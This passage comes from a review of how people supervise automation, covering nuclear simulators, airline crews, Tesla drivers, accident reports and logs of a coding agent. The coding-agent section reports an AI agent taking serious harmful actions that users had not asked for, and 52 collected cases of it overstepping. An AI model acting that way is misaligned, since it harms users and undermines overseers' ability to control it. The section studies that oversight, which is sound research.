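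Jamieson and Skraaning also reanalysed an earlier experiment in a simulator belonging to the French electricity company EDF. The table compares the two.

| Feature | French experiment | Halden experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Apparently six, working individually | Eight crews of three licensed operators |
| Conditions | Three degrees of procedure automation | Manual work and three degrees of automation |
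| Routine performance | More efficient with automation | Not measured |
| Performance after a failure | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Situation awareness | No significant effect | Increased with automation |
| Workload | No significant effect | No significant effect |

The figure of six is an inference from the published statistics. The slides describe the French participants as mostly engineers in one place and as licensed operators in another, so the experiment is uncertain evidence about professionals. The participants also didn't have to use the procedure system, which could have hidden its effects. The result shows that automation can improve routine work without a measurable loss elsewhere, but with six people, only a very large loss would have been measurable.

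In a 2009 experiment at Halden, researchers looked directly for operators who had fallen out of the loop. Automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when something failed. The researchers expected trouble because the operators had never worked with automation that controlled a whole plant. They searched the performance data, videos and interviews, and identified 17 episodes in which operators were probably out of the loop and 127 in which they seemed to be in it. Experts then examined the 17 more closely. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, the expected loss of performance did not appear.

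This is useful evidence that experienced operators can keep up with extensive automation, but weaker evidence that the automation had no drawbacks. The experiment varied the displays, staffing and scenario difficulty but apparently not the degree of automation, and it had no manual condition to show how well the same operators would have done without it.

For a 1998 study, experts classified six realistic scenarios as having high or low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to reproduce the classification from the simulator's records, by counting how often automatic devices acted, how long they were active and how much work the operators did by hand. Depending on the formula, they could get almost any classification. In a student experiment, the researcher can give one group a more powerful aid and keep everything else the same, but in a plant, the situations that activate more automation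 also tend to give operators different work. This makes it hard to tell which of the two affects their performance.

### Whether the right thing failed

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues disputed the 2020 study's conclusions in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" means degree of automation). Three of them had also written the 2014 meta-analysis. They welcomed the attempt to test professionals but argued that the Halden experiment had not created the situation their theory describes.

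The lumberjack effect concerns people whose automation stops working or makes a mistake. At Halden, a valve failed but the procedure system kept working. A system designed to help operators with plant faults might help them deal with a stuck valve, and more automation might help them more. To test the effect, Wickens and colleagues would have wanted the system to suddenly stop working, recommend a wrong step or fail to report a critical problem.

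The distinction is less sharp for the crew than for the engineer. After the valve stuck, the procedure system could not finish its task, so the operators lost some of its help. Faulty equipment often causes automation failures in real workplaces, too. But the procedure stopped, which gave the operators a cue to look for a problem. If the system had marked the valve as closed and gone on to the next step, the crew would have had to discover the contradiction on their own. The Halden experiment therefore shows little about how well professionals catch silent errors in their automation.

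Wickens and colleagues also questioned the measure of awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important eight plant readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' ratings. An operator could know that a relief valve's position was very important without knowing whether the valve was open. An operator could also score well from general knowledge of the plant.

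General knowledge alone can't explain why the same crews scored higher with more automation. But the questions came at the end, so an operator who took 20 minutes to understand the problem could give the same answers as one who understood it at once. The operators did not have to recall one brief event, though, because the stuck valve kept causing trouble throughout the scenario and gave them reason to keep track of it. The result suggests that crews with more automation ended with a better idea of what mattered, but not that they knew more when the valve failed.

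The published statistics also imply that the awareness analysis used answers from 22 individuals. Operators in the same crew saw the same events and talked to each other, so their answers were probably related. If the analysis treated them as independent, it overstated how certain the increase was.

Statistical power was also in dispute. An experiment with eight crews has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two conditions only if the average difference is nearly 1.2 times the standard deviation of the individual crews' differences. If that standard deviation were 60 seconds, crews would have to take about 70 seconds longer on average with high automation for the experiment to have that chance. A 30-second delay could matter in a plant and still easily go undetected.

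A reanalysis that added data from two more scenarios again found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). Its stated power was 94%, which makes a large effect less likely but doesn't rule out a small one, because power is calculated for an assumed effect size. A confidence interval for the delay would be more useful to a designer than either p-value, since it would show how long a delay is consistent with the data.

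Using the same crews in all four conditions made the experiment more sensitive by removing differences in skill between crews. It also exposed every crew to a stuck relief valve four times. In 24 of the 32 scenario runs, the crew had already encountered one, so the study is mostly about repeated failures rather than first ones. Even with this repetition, some crews failed to find the solution, and others were slow to apply it again when the surrounding problem changed.

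Wickens and colleagues also objected that the Halden experiment had no measure of routine performance, so it could not compare the benefits of automation in normal work with its costs after a failure. They thought the operators' negative ratings deserved more weight. Those ratings could reflect unfamiliar equipment or a dislike of automation, but experienced operators may also notice problems that a few scenarios do not reveal.

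In their reply, *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning kept their sceptical conclusion and again cautioned designers about the lack of evidence from complex workplaces. Wickens and colleagues regard the question as open. Both sides accept that student experiments cannot settle what happens in a control room, so their positions are closer than the tone of the exchange suggests.

The Halden study gives designers good reason not to assume that every increase in automation will make professionals much worse at handling faults. It does not show that professionals are immune to the lumberjack effect, since the procedure system never misled them and the study could have missed a moderate loss. A better test would make the procedure system report that a valve was closed when it was open. Comparing two degrees of automation, with one such failure per crew, would take 186 crews by the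 earlier calculation, which assumed detection rates of 50% and 30%. At three people per crew, that is 558 licensed operators.

### Using novices to study professional work

Because operators are scarce, researchers can start with novices and then check the results on a smaller group of professionals. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did this in a research programme on common control-room tasks. It ran three large experiments that included novices, then tested formerly licensed operators in a full-scope simulator. The NRC reports that this final study further validated the earlier findings.

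This agreement is encouraging for research with novices, but it applies only to the tasks that the NRC tested. Novices and operators may find the same display confusing but differ in how long they trust it after months of normal work. Researchers would need a similar comparison for silent automation failures before using student results to predict how operators respond to them.

Demand for such evidence is likely to grow. *A Level-of-Automation Testbed for Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) describes economic pressure to consider more automation in advanced reactors nearing deployment. A testbed lets researchers compare ways of dividing work between operators and machines before a plant is built around one. Its results will be relevant to monitoring only if some tests include automation that makes errors without alerting the operator.

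### What a simulator still changes

Pilots and nuclear operators practise emergencies in simulators, so they have good reason to expect one there, however realistic the simulator is. This probably makes them better at finding silent failures than they would be at work. The 55% miss rate among the airline pilots is therefore more worrying, although pilots flying real passengers would also have more reason to be careful.

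Expecting trouble also makes a false alarm more believable, as with the carburettor light. Suppose that engine fires occur on one flight in 100,000, and that a warning detects 99% of them but also comes on falsely on one flight in 10,000. On a real flight, a warning is then correct only about 9% of the time. A pilot who expects a fire in one simulator session out of four should consider the same warning more than 99.9% likely to be correct before checking any other instrument. The pilots in the 1998 study still had normal engine readings that should have made them doubt the warning. All of them obeyed it in the simulator, but they might not all do so in flight.

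Consequences also affect the two errors differently. Shutting down a real engine can force a landing at another airport and lead to an investigation. Shutting down a simulated one has no such consequences, so pilots may accept a false warning more readily in a simulator. Missing a wrong altitude is also harmless there, which may make them less careful, but professionals who know that researchers are recording their performance may try harder than usual. Correcting a simulator result for all these influences would require knowing how large each one is.

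Short sessions are less of a problem when professionals have years of experience with the equipment being simulated, as the 747 pilots did. That experience doesn't cover a new aid, such as the automation at Halden, which the operators had never seen control a whole plant.

Researchers could make better use of the simulator training that professionals already receive. An airline could add one silent automation error to an ordinary training session and record only each crew's first response. It could collect first responses from 200 crews this way without paying for a separate experiment. The crews would still expect some kind of emergency, but they would have less reason to expect an automation error if most sessions didn't contain one.

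## Observation of real operations and accident investigations

People in a simulator expect trouble, and nothing they do there can hurt anyone. Researchers can avoid both problems by watching people at their normal work. But in that setting the researchers don't introduce the failures themselves, so they don't know how many there were to find.

### Nuclear operators who changed the control room

In the 1990s Randall Mumaw, Emilie Roth, Kim Vicente and Catherine Burns observed and interviewed nuclear power plant operators during normal operation, work they described in *There Is More to Monitoring a Nuclear Power Plant than Meets the Eye* (2000). In *Finishing the Interface Design*, Roth says people commonly assumed that a normal shift is placid and that monitoring it mainly tests vigilance. The team studied two Canadian plants, one with almost entirely hard-wired analogue instruments and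 a newer one with somewhat more computer displays. *Operator monitoring during normal operations* (1997), apparently an earlier account of the same field work, reports a sample of 27 operators and more than 200 hours.

Mumaw and colleagues found that operators had to pick out the findings that mattered from a great deal of noise, and rarely had to detect a faint signal against a quiet background. A report for the NRC lists some of the reasons. Each of a plant's thousands of components is reliable, but some are always faulty or out of service, and so are some of the displays. Many displays give a reading without the value it should have, and they show little about what the automatic controllers are doing. The operator has to work out whether an unusual reading comes from a leak, a broken sensor or a pump that technicians have taken apart.

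Operators coped by changing their surroundings, which Roth calls "finishing the design." They suppressed meaningless changes, made important readings stand out and created signals that the designers had not planned. For example, an operator who wanted to watch one chart recorder in a long row might leave its door open. Operators also moved alarm thresholds so that an alarm would sound when a tank reached the level at which they needed to act.

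Resetting the alarm lets the operator respond to a prompt instead of having to keep watch. Participants in most laboratory experiments can't do this. In the gauge experiment, an alarm set to sound whenever a pointer left the centre would have alerted participants to every failure that the software missed. Experiments with fixed displays may therefore underestimate how well experienced operators notice problems in real work, where they can set up their own prompts.

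More computers did not necessarily make monitoring easier. *More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations* describes a later study of 11 operators, observed for about 88 hours in a plant with more automation and more computer displays. Operators again kept their workload manageable, but they needed to know more about the interface. The NRC report describes operators in a computerised control room who could choose the scale, range and format of almost any display. They mostly picked a few displays that gave a good overview and left them up, because paging through the others took effort and made it harder to keep the whole plant in mind.

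The observations are good evidence of how operators monitor, but they don't measure how often operators miss problems. Two hundred hours is only a little over seven hours per operator, and people tend to be conscientious with a researcher beside them. A visiting researcher would probably not have seen operators sleeping on duty, as control-room operators did at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. The NRC shut the plant down in 1987 after learning of this, and it stayed closed for two years.

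### Airline crews on ordinary flights

*Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) reports observations from 60 ordinary flights at three airlines. Berman, an airline pilot, sat in the spare cockpit seat and recorded every departure from the written procedures, however small, and whether anyone corrected it. The researchers called these departures "deviations" because some were harmless or even sensible. Berman recorded 899 of them, an average of 15 per flight.

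| Type of deviation | Observed | Caught and corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Primary procedures, such as setting up the aircraft's systems | 314 | 111 (35%) |
| Checklists | 194 | 28 (14%) |
| Monitoring | 391 | 22 (6%) |
| All | 899 | 161 (18%) |

The most common monitoring deviation was a late or omitted altitude call. A pilot has to call out when the aircraft is 1,000 feet from the altitude at which it will level off, just before an automatic chime sounds. In 137 cases the pilots left out the call or made it only after the chime, and Dismukes and Berman estimate that this happened about a third of the time. It usually does no harm, because the autopilot almost always levels off anyway. But if the crew has set up the automation wrongly, the chime may not sound either, and a pilot who has come to wait for it may get no warning.

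Crews corrected some kinds of deviation far more often than others. They caught 14 of 18 errors on the panel that controls the autopilot, but only one of 113 omitted verifications. One possible reason is that a wrong setting may soon have a visible effect, which an omitted check does not.

Crews did not always act on what they noticed. Eleven approaches were "unstabilized," meaning that the aircraft's speed, path or engine power was outside the limits for landing. On eight, the crew continued past the height at which the rules required them to abandon the landing. All eight came within limits before touchdown, one only 200 feet above the ground. The monitoring pilot often omitted the required warning, perhaps thinking that the flying pilot already knew or was too busy to listen. Rank may also have mattered. Captains who were monitoring pointed out 28% of the first officer's deviations, while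 first officers pointed out 12% of the captain's. The data can't show whether first officers noticed less or were less willing to speak.

The 18% figure measures how many deviations crews corrected, not how many they noticed, because a pilot who sees a trivial slip and says nothing counts as having missed it. If crews silently noticed 200 of the uncorrected deviations, they noticed 40% of the total. The figure could also be too high, because Berman may have missed some deviations himself, and those that somebody corrects aloud are easier to record. If he overlooked 300 uncorrected ones, crews corrected only 13%. Nobody can check, since only one observer could go on each flight.

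Dismukes and Berman compare their result of 18% with an earlier programme of cockpit observation, in which crews caught 36% of errors, and with a simulator study in which they detected and managed 63%. They suggest that simulators don't fully reproduce the pressures of real flights, but also that their own count included smaller deviations than the other two did. The difference between 18% and 63% is therefore a poor measure of how much better pilots handle errors in simulators than on real flights.

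Of 518 deviations that the researchers traced on 31 flights, 89% had no visible consequence beyond weakening a safeguard, and 44 put the aircraft into an undesired state, such as a wrong speed. Crews had a very large number of chances to deviate, and the researchers estimated that they did so in well under 1% of them. Nearly all the deviations were the crews' own, so the figures are better evidence of how well pilots check each other than of how often they miss a failure of the automation.

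### Drivers who supervise their cars

In cars, researchers can replace the observer with cameras and record months of ordinary trips. Lex Fridman and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did this for *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019). Autopilot steers and keeps its distance from other cars, but the driver has to supervise. Drivers in the study covered about 112,000 miles with Autopilot on, roughly a third of their total. Of the nearly 19,000 disengagements the researchers examined, they classed almost half as responses to tricky situations. They concluded that drivers had kept their "functional vigilance," the ability to notice and handle what Autopilot could not.

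The choice of events favoured that conclusion, because the researchers examined disengagements, and a driver who takes over in a tricky situation has already noticed it. If a driver overlooks a hazard that comes to nothing, perhaps because the other car moves away, there is no disengagement to examine. The drivers were also early users of a system that often needed help, and Fridman and colleagues suggested that frequent tricky situations may have kept them attentive.

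Studies that measured attention directly were less reassuring. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Alberto Morando, Pnina Gershon and colleagues, 2021) examined 290 occasions on which drivers switched Autopilot off. Drivers looked at the road less before they took over than afterwards, when they were driving by hand. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Ian Reagan and colleagues, 2021) found that after a month with a Volvo that could steer itself in its lane, drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. Only about ten people drove that car, so the size of the change is uncertain.

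Reminders change this behaviour but do not necessarily restore attention. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, reported on 14 people who drove just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot. The car gave them 3,858 attention reminders, about one every three miles. Drivers learned the pattern of the reminders and responded before they escalated, which let them do other things in between. A driver who touches the wheel after every reminder may still know little about what is happening on the road.

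These findings contradict Fridman's less than they seem to. Drivers may look away more often and still catch failures that are frequent or slow to develop. Looking away matters most when a failure is rare and develops quickly, and a few hundred thousand miles of driving include few such failures.

*Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) collects users' accounts of a system that does more of the driving, Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which also handles turns and city streets under the driver's supervision. Some users compared the job to supervising another driver. The car could behave inconsistently even on familiar routes, so they had to keep watching it, and its spacing, timing or choice of manoeuvre sometimes made them intervene at once. These accounts explain why supervising can be demanding, but they cover only the problems that users noticed.

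Official complaints are also incomplete evidence. In October 2025 the US road safety regulator opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas, after 58 reports of traffic violations, such as running red lights, with Full Self-Driving in use. The reports suggest that some of the system's wrong actions get past the supervising driver, but they can't show how many others drivers stopped, or how many went unreported because there was no oncoming traffic.

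### What the logs of a coding agent record

Software companies can observe supervision on a far larger scale, because their products record what users do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people used Claude Code between late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions, and this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns (stretches of work between the agent's starting and stopping) in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%.

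Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That would mean experienced users choose to supervise, and the rise in interruptions does suggest that many of them are watching. But users who stop approving each action also lose the chance to reject one. Suppose a new user gets three requests per turn and rejects 3% of them. They then reject something in about 9% of turns and interrupt in 5%, so they object in up to 14% of turns. If an experienced user approves everything automatically and interrupts in 9% of turns, they interrupt nearly twice as often as the new user but object less often overall.

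Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than errors. Anthropic used Claude to classify 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other interruptions came from users who already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Experienced users may also attempt harder work, which would require more interruptions even if they were no more attentive.

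The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so many users can wait for the agent to stop and then look at the result, much as they would review a proposal. About one turn in a thousand ran longer than 45 minutes in early January 2026; the previous autumn, the equivalent threshold was 25 minutes. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later analysis of about 400,000 sessions, found that a typical session had about four turns, with some ten actions by the agent in each. Users judged to be experts got about 12 actions from each instruction and novices about five, so the people best able to recognise a bad action tend to let more actions go by between instructions.

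Anthropic reported that users were approving 97% of permission prompts by August 2026, compared with 93% in an earlier account by the company. Yet they rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so approval is evidently not always automatic. A user may also reject a plan that contains no mistake because they disagree about what to build.

We can infer almost nothing about missed failures from the approval rate alone. If 100 of 10,000 requests are dangerous and users reject 300 in all, every case in the table would produce the same log.

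| Dangerous requests rejected | Harmless requests rejected | Approval rate | Share of dangerous requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 97% | 100% |
| 14 | 286 | 97% | 14% |
| 0 | 300 | 97% | 0% |

Telling these apart requires knowing which requests were dangerous. In the study with 1,053 testers, the researchers knew because they had planted a dangerous command, and the result was close to the middle row. This is seldom known in real sessions. When Anthropic wanted genuine cases in which its agent had overstepped, it assembled only 52, all of them actions that an employee had refused or that somebody had flagged afterwards. The collection could not include harmful actions that nobody noticed.

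Users' settings also filter which requests appear. Anthropic reports that by June 2026 about half of the active users of the terminal version had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. If users exempt commands they consider safe, the remaining prompts should be somewhat riskier, which makes approving 97% of them look worse. If they exempt commands because the prompts annoy them, the statistic leaves out some of the most dangerous commands.

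One comparison comes closer to measuring outcomes. Among real sessions from May and June 2026 that a safety system had flagged for review, Anthropic found serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. This is consistent with users approving actions that the classifier would have blocked. But these are percentages of flagged sessions, so the rates across all sessions also depend on how often sessions in each mode are flagged. If the system flagged one manual session in 1,000 and three auto-mode sessions in 1,000, serious harm would be slightly more common in auto mode, at 72 per million sessions against 63. Users also may choose manual approval for riskier work.

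Evidence of success is similarly incomplete. In the 400,000-session analysis, Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if a model judged that the user had achieved the goal and there was firm evidence, such as passing tests. The company did not observe what later happened to the code. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, every silent defect passed the automatic checks, so a log might have recorded those jobs as successes.

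### The Royal Majesty

Accident investigators work backwards from an indisputable failure. They can often reconstruct minute by minute what the supervisor could have seen, in more detail than any log of normal work provides.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published a report in 1997 on the grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty. The ship left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. Within about an hour, the cable to the antenna of its satellite navigation receiver came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from heading and speed without correcting for drift from wind and current. The autopilot kept steering by these estimates. At 10:25 the next evening, the ship ran aground on a shoal off Nantucket, Massachusetts, about 17 miles off course, but nobody was hurt.

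The failure had been visible for more than 33 hours. The satellite receiver had given a short series of beeps and then displayed "DR" in small type. The officers plotted the ship's position every hour, but they took it from the same receiver, so some thirty checks in a row agreed with the planned route. Loran-C, an older radio navigation system, was working and could have revealed the error, but the officers kept it as a backup for the satellite receiver and did not use it to check the receiver's position. If the ship drifted at a steady rate, one comparison 12 hours after the cable came loose would have shown a gap of about six miles between the two positions.

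Two automatic alarms also failed. The autopilot's alarm compared the receiver's position with the autopilot's own dead reckoning, but the receiver was now also estimating position from heading and speed, so the two agreed and the alarm did not sound. The depth alarm might have warned of the shoal, but its threshold was zero metres.

On the last evening, what could be seen outside the ship began to conflict with the display. The chief officer saw a radar target about where he expected the first buoy on the approach to Boston. It was actually a different buoy, which marked a wreck, but he did not check. The second officer, who took over the watch, did not see the next buoy but told the captain that he had. Lookouts reported red lights, and later blue and white water ahead, but the second officer still did not change course.

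In terms of the four steps, the officers looked often enough, but for most of the voyage they looked at something that could not show them the problem. Later, when they had good evidence, they explained it away or did not act on it. The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on the automation, the second officer's failure to respond to several cues, the company's training, and the design of the bridge system and its procedures.

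A display that seems to show more than it measures can mislead people in any control room. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a relief valve stuck open, but its indicator light went out and operators concluded that it had closed. According to the NRC report, the light only showed whether the device that moved the valve was receiving power.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

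On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. One operator was supervising from the driver's seat and had a few seconds to respond, rather than a day and a half. The NTSB's 2019 report combines the car's records with video of the operator.

| Time | The automation | The operator |
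|---|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds before impact | Detected an object, which it first classed as a vehicle | Looking down during most of the seconds that followed |
| 1.2 seconds before | Recognised that a collision was imminent, but held back from braking for one second | |
| About 1 second before | | Looked up at the road |
| 0.2 seconds before | Sounded an alert and began to slow the car | |
| 0.02 seconds before | | Took hold of the steering, which switched the automation off |
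| 0.7 seconds after | | Braked |

The software changed its classification of the detected object several times, and each time it lost the record of where the object had been heading. It never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. The operator could see none of this, and the car gave no signal until braking could no longer help.

The operator did not need that signal, because the road was visible through the windscreen. At 44 miles an hour the car covered about 20 metres a second. A driver who took two seconds to react and then braked hard would have stopped in roughly 67 metres, so seeing Herzberg 3.4 seconds before impact would have been enough to avoid the collision. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. This operator had looked away from the road for about a third of the time the car was moving, towards a phone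 streaming a television show.

The NTSB named that inattention as the probable cause, but Uber had removed much of what might have compensated for it. Uber disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash and found that its braking system would have avoided the collision in 17. Some months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of people in each car from two to one, so nobody else was there to object to the operator's phone use. A camera recorded the operator, but managers rarely reviewed the video. The NTSB listed ineffective oversight of operators and the lack of measures against automation complacency among the contributing causes.

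Uber delayed braking by one second to prevent needless emergency stops when the software falsely detected a hazard. In signal detection terms, the designers set a strict criterion for the machine and relied on a person to catch the hazards it let through. This can be sensible if the person is watching, and Uber could have checked its recordings to see whether operators were.

### Selection and hindsight

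Accident reports can show that a chain of events is possible, and they are particularly good at identifying defences that failed together, but they can't show how often people monitor badly. Suppose that 1,000 ships lose their satellite signal and that officers on 998 of them notice within the hour. Investigators will write reports only on the two ships whose crews missed the failure. Even if both reports are accurate, a reader couldn't tell from them that 99.8% of crews caught it.

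A factor found in most accidents may be equally common when nothing goes wrong. Dismukes and Berman cite a 1994 NTSB study that found inadequate monitoring or challenging in 84% of the major airline accidents attributed to crews over a 12-year period. But the crews Berman observed averaged 6.5 monitoring deviations per flight, and all of them landed safely. Investigators look for lapses that contributed to the crash, which is a stricter standard than Berman's, but an equally close review of an ordinary flight would probably find lapses too.

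Comparing accidents with normal work can correct for this. The 1994 study found that 55% of the accident flights were running late, a much higher share than among other flights. This suggests that time pressure is a risk, though Berman saw no more deviations on late flights than on punctual ones. Dismukes and Berman reconcile the two results by arguing that a single error rarely causes an accident, and that several pressures and chance events usually have to coincide.

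Hindsight is harder to remove. On the last evening of the Royal Majesty's voyage, a radar target appeared at about the place and time the chief officer expected a buoy, and he took it as confirmation of the ship's position. A reader who knows where the ship really was sees that target as a missed warning. Investigators could test how obvious such a cue was by giving the same charts and radar pictures to other officers who don't know how the voyage ended.

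Companies could also collect the cases that accident reports leave out. A shipping line could record every loss of satellite signal in its fleet and when the officers responded. After a few years it would know how many of these failures its crews had caught and how quickly.
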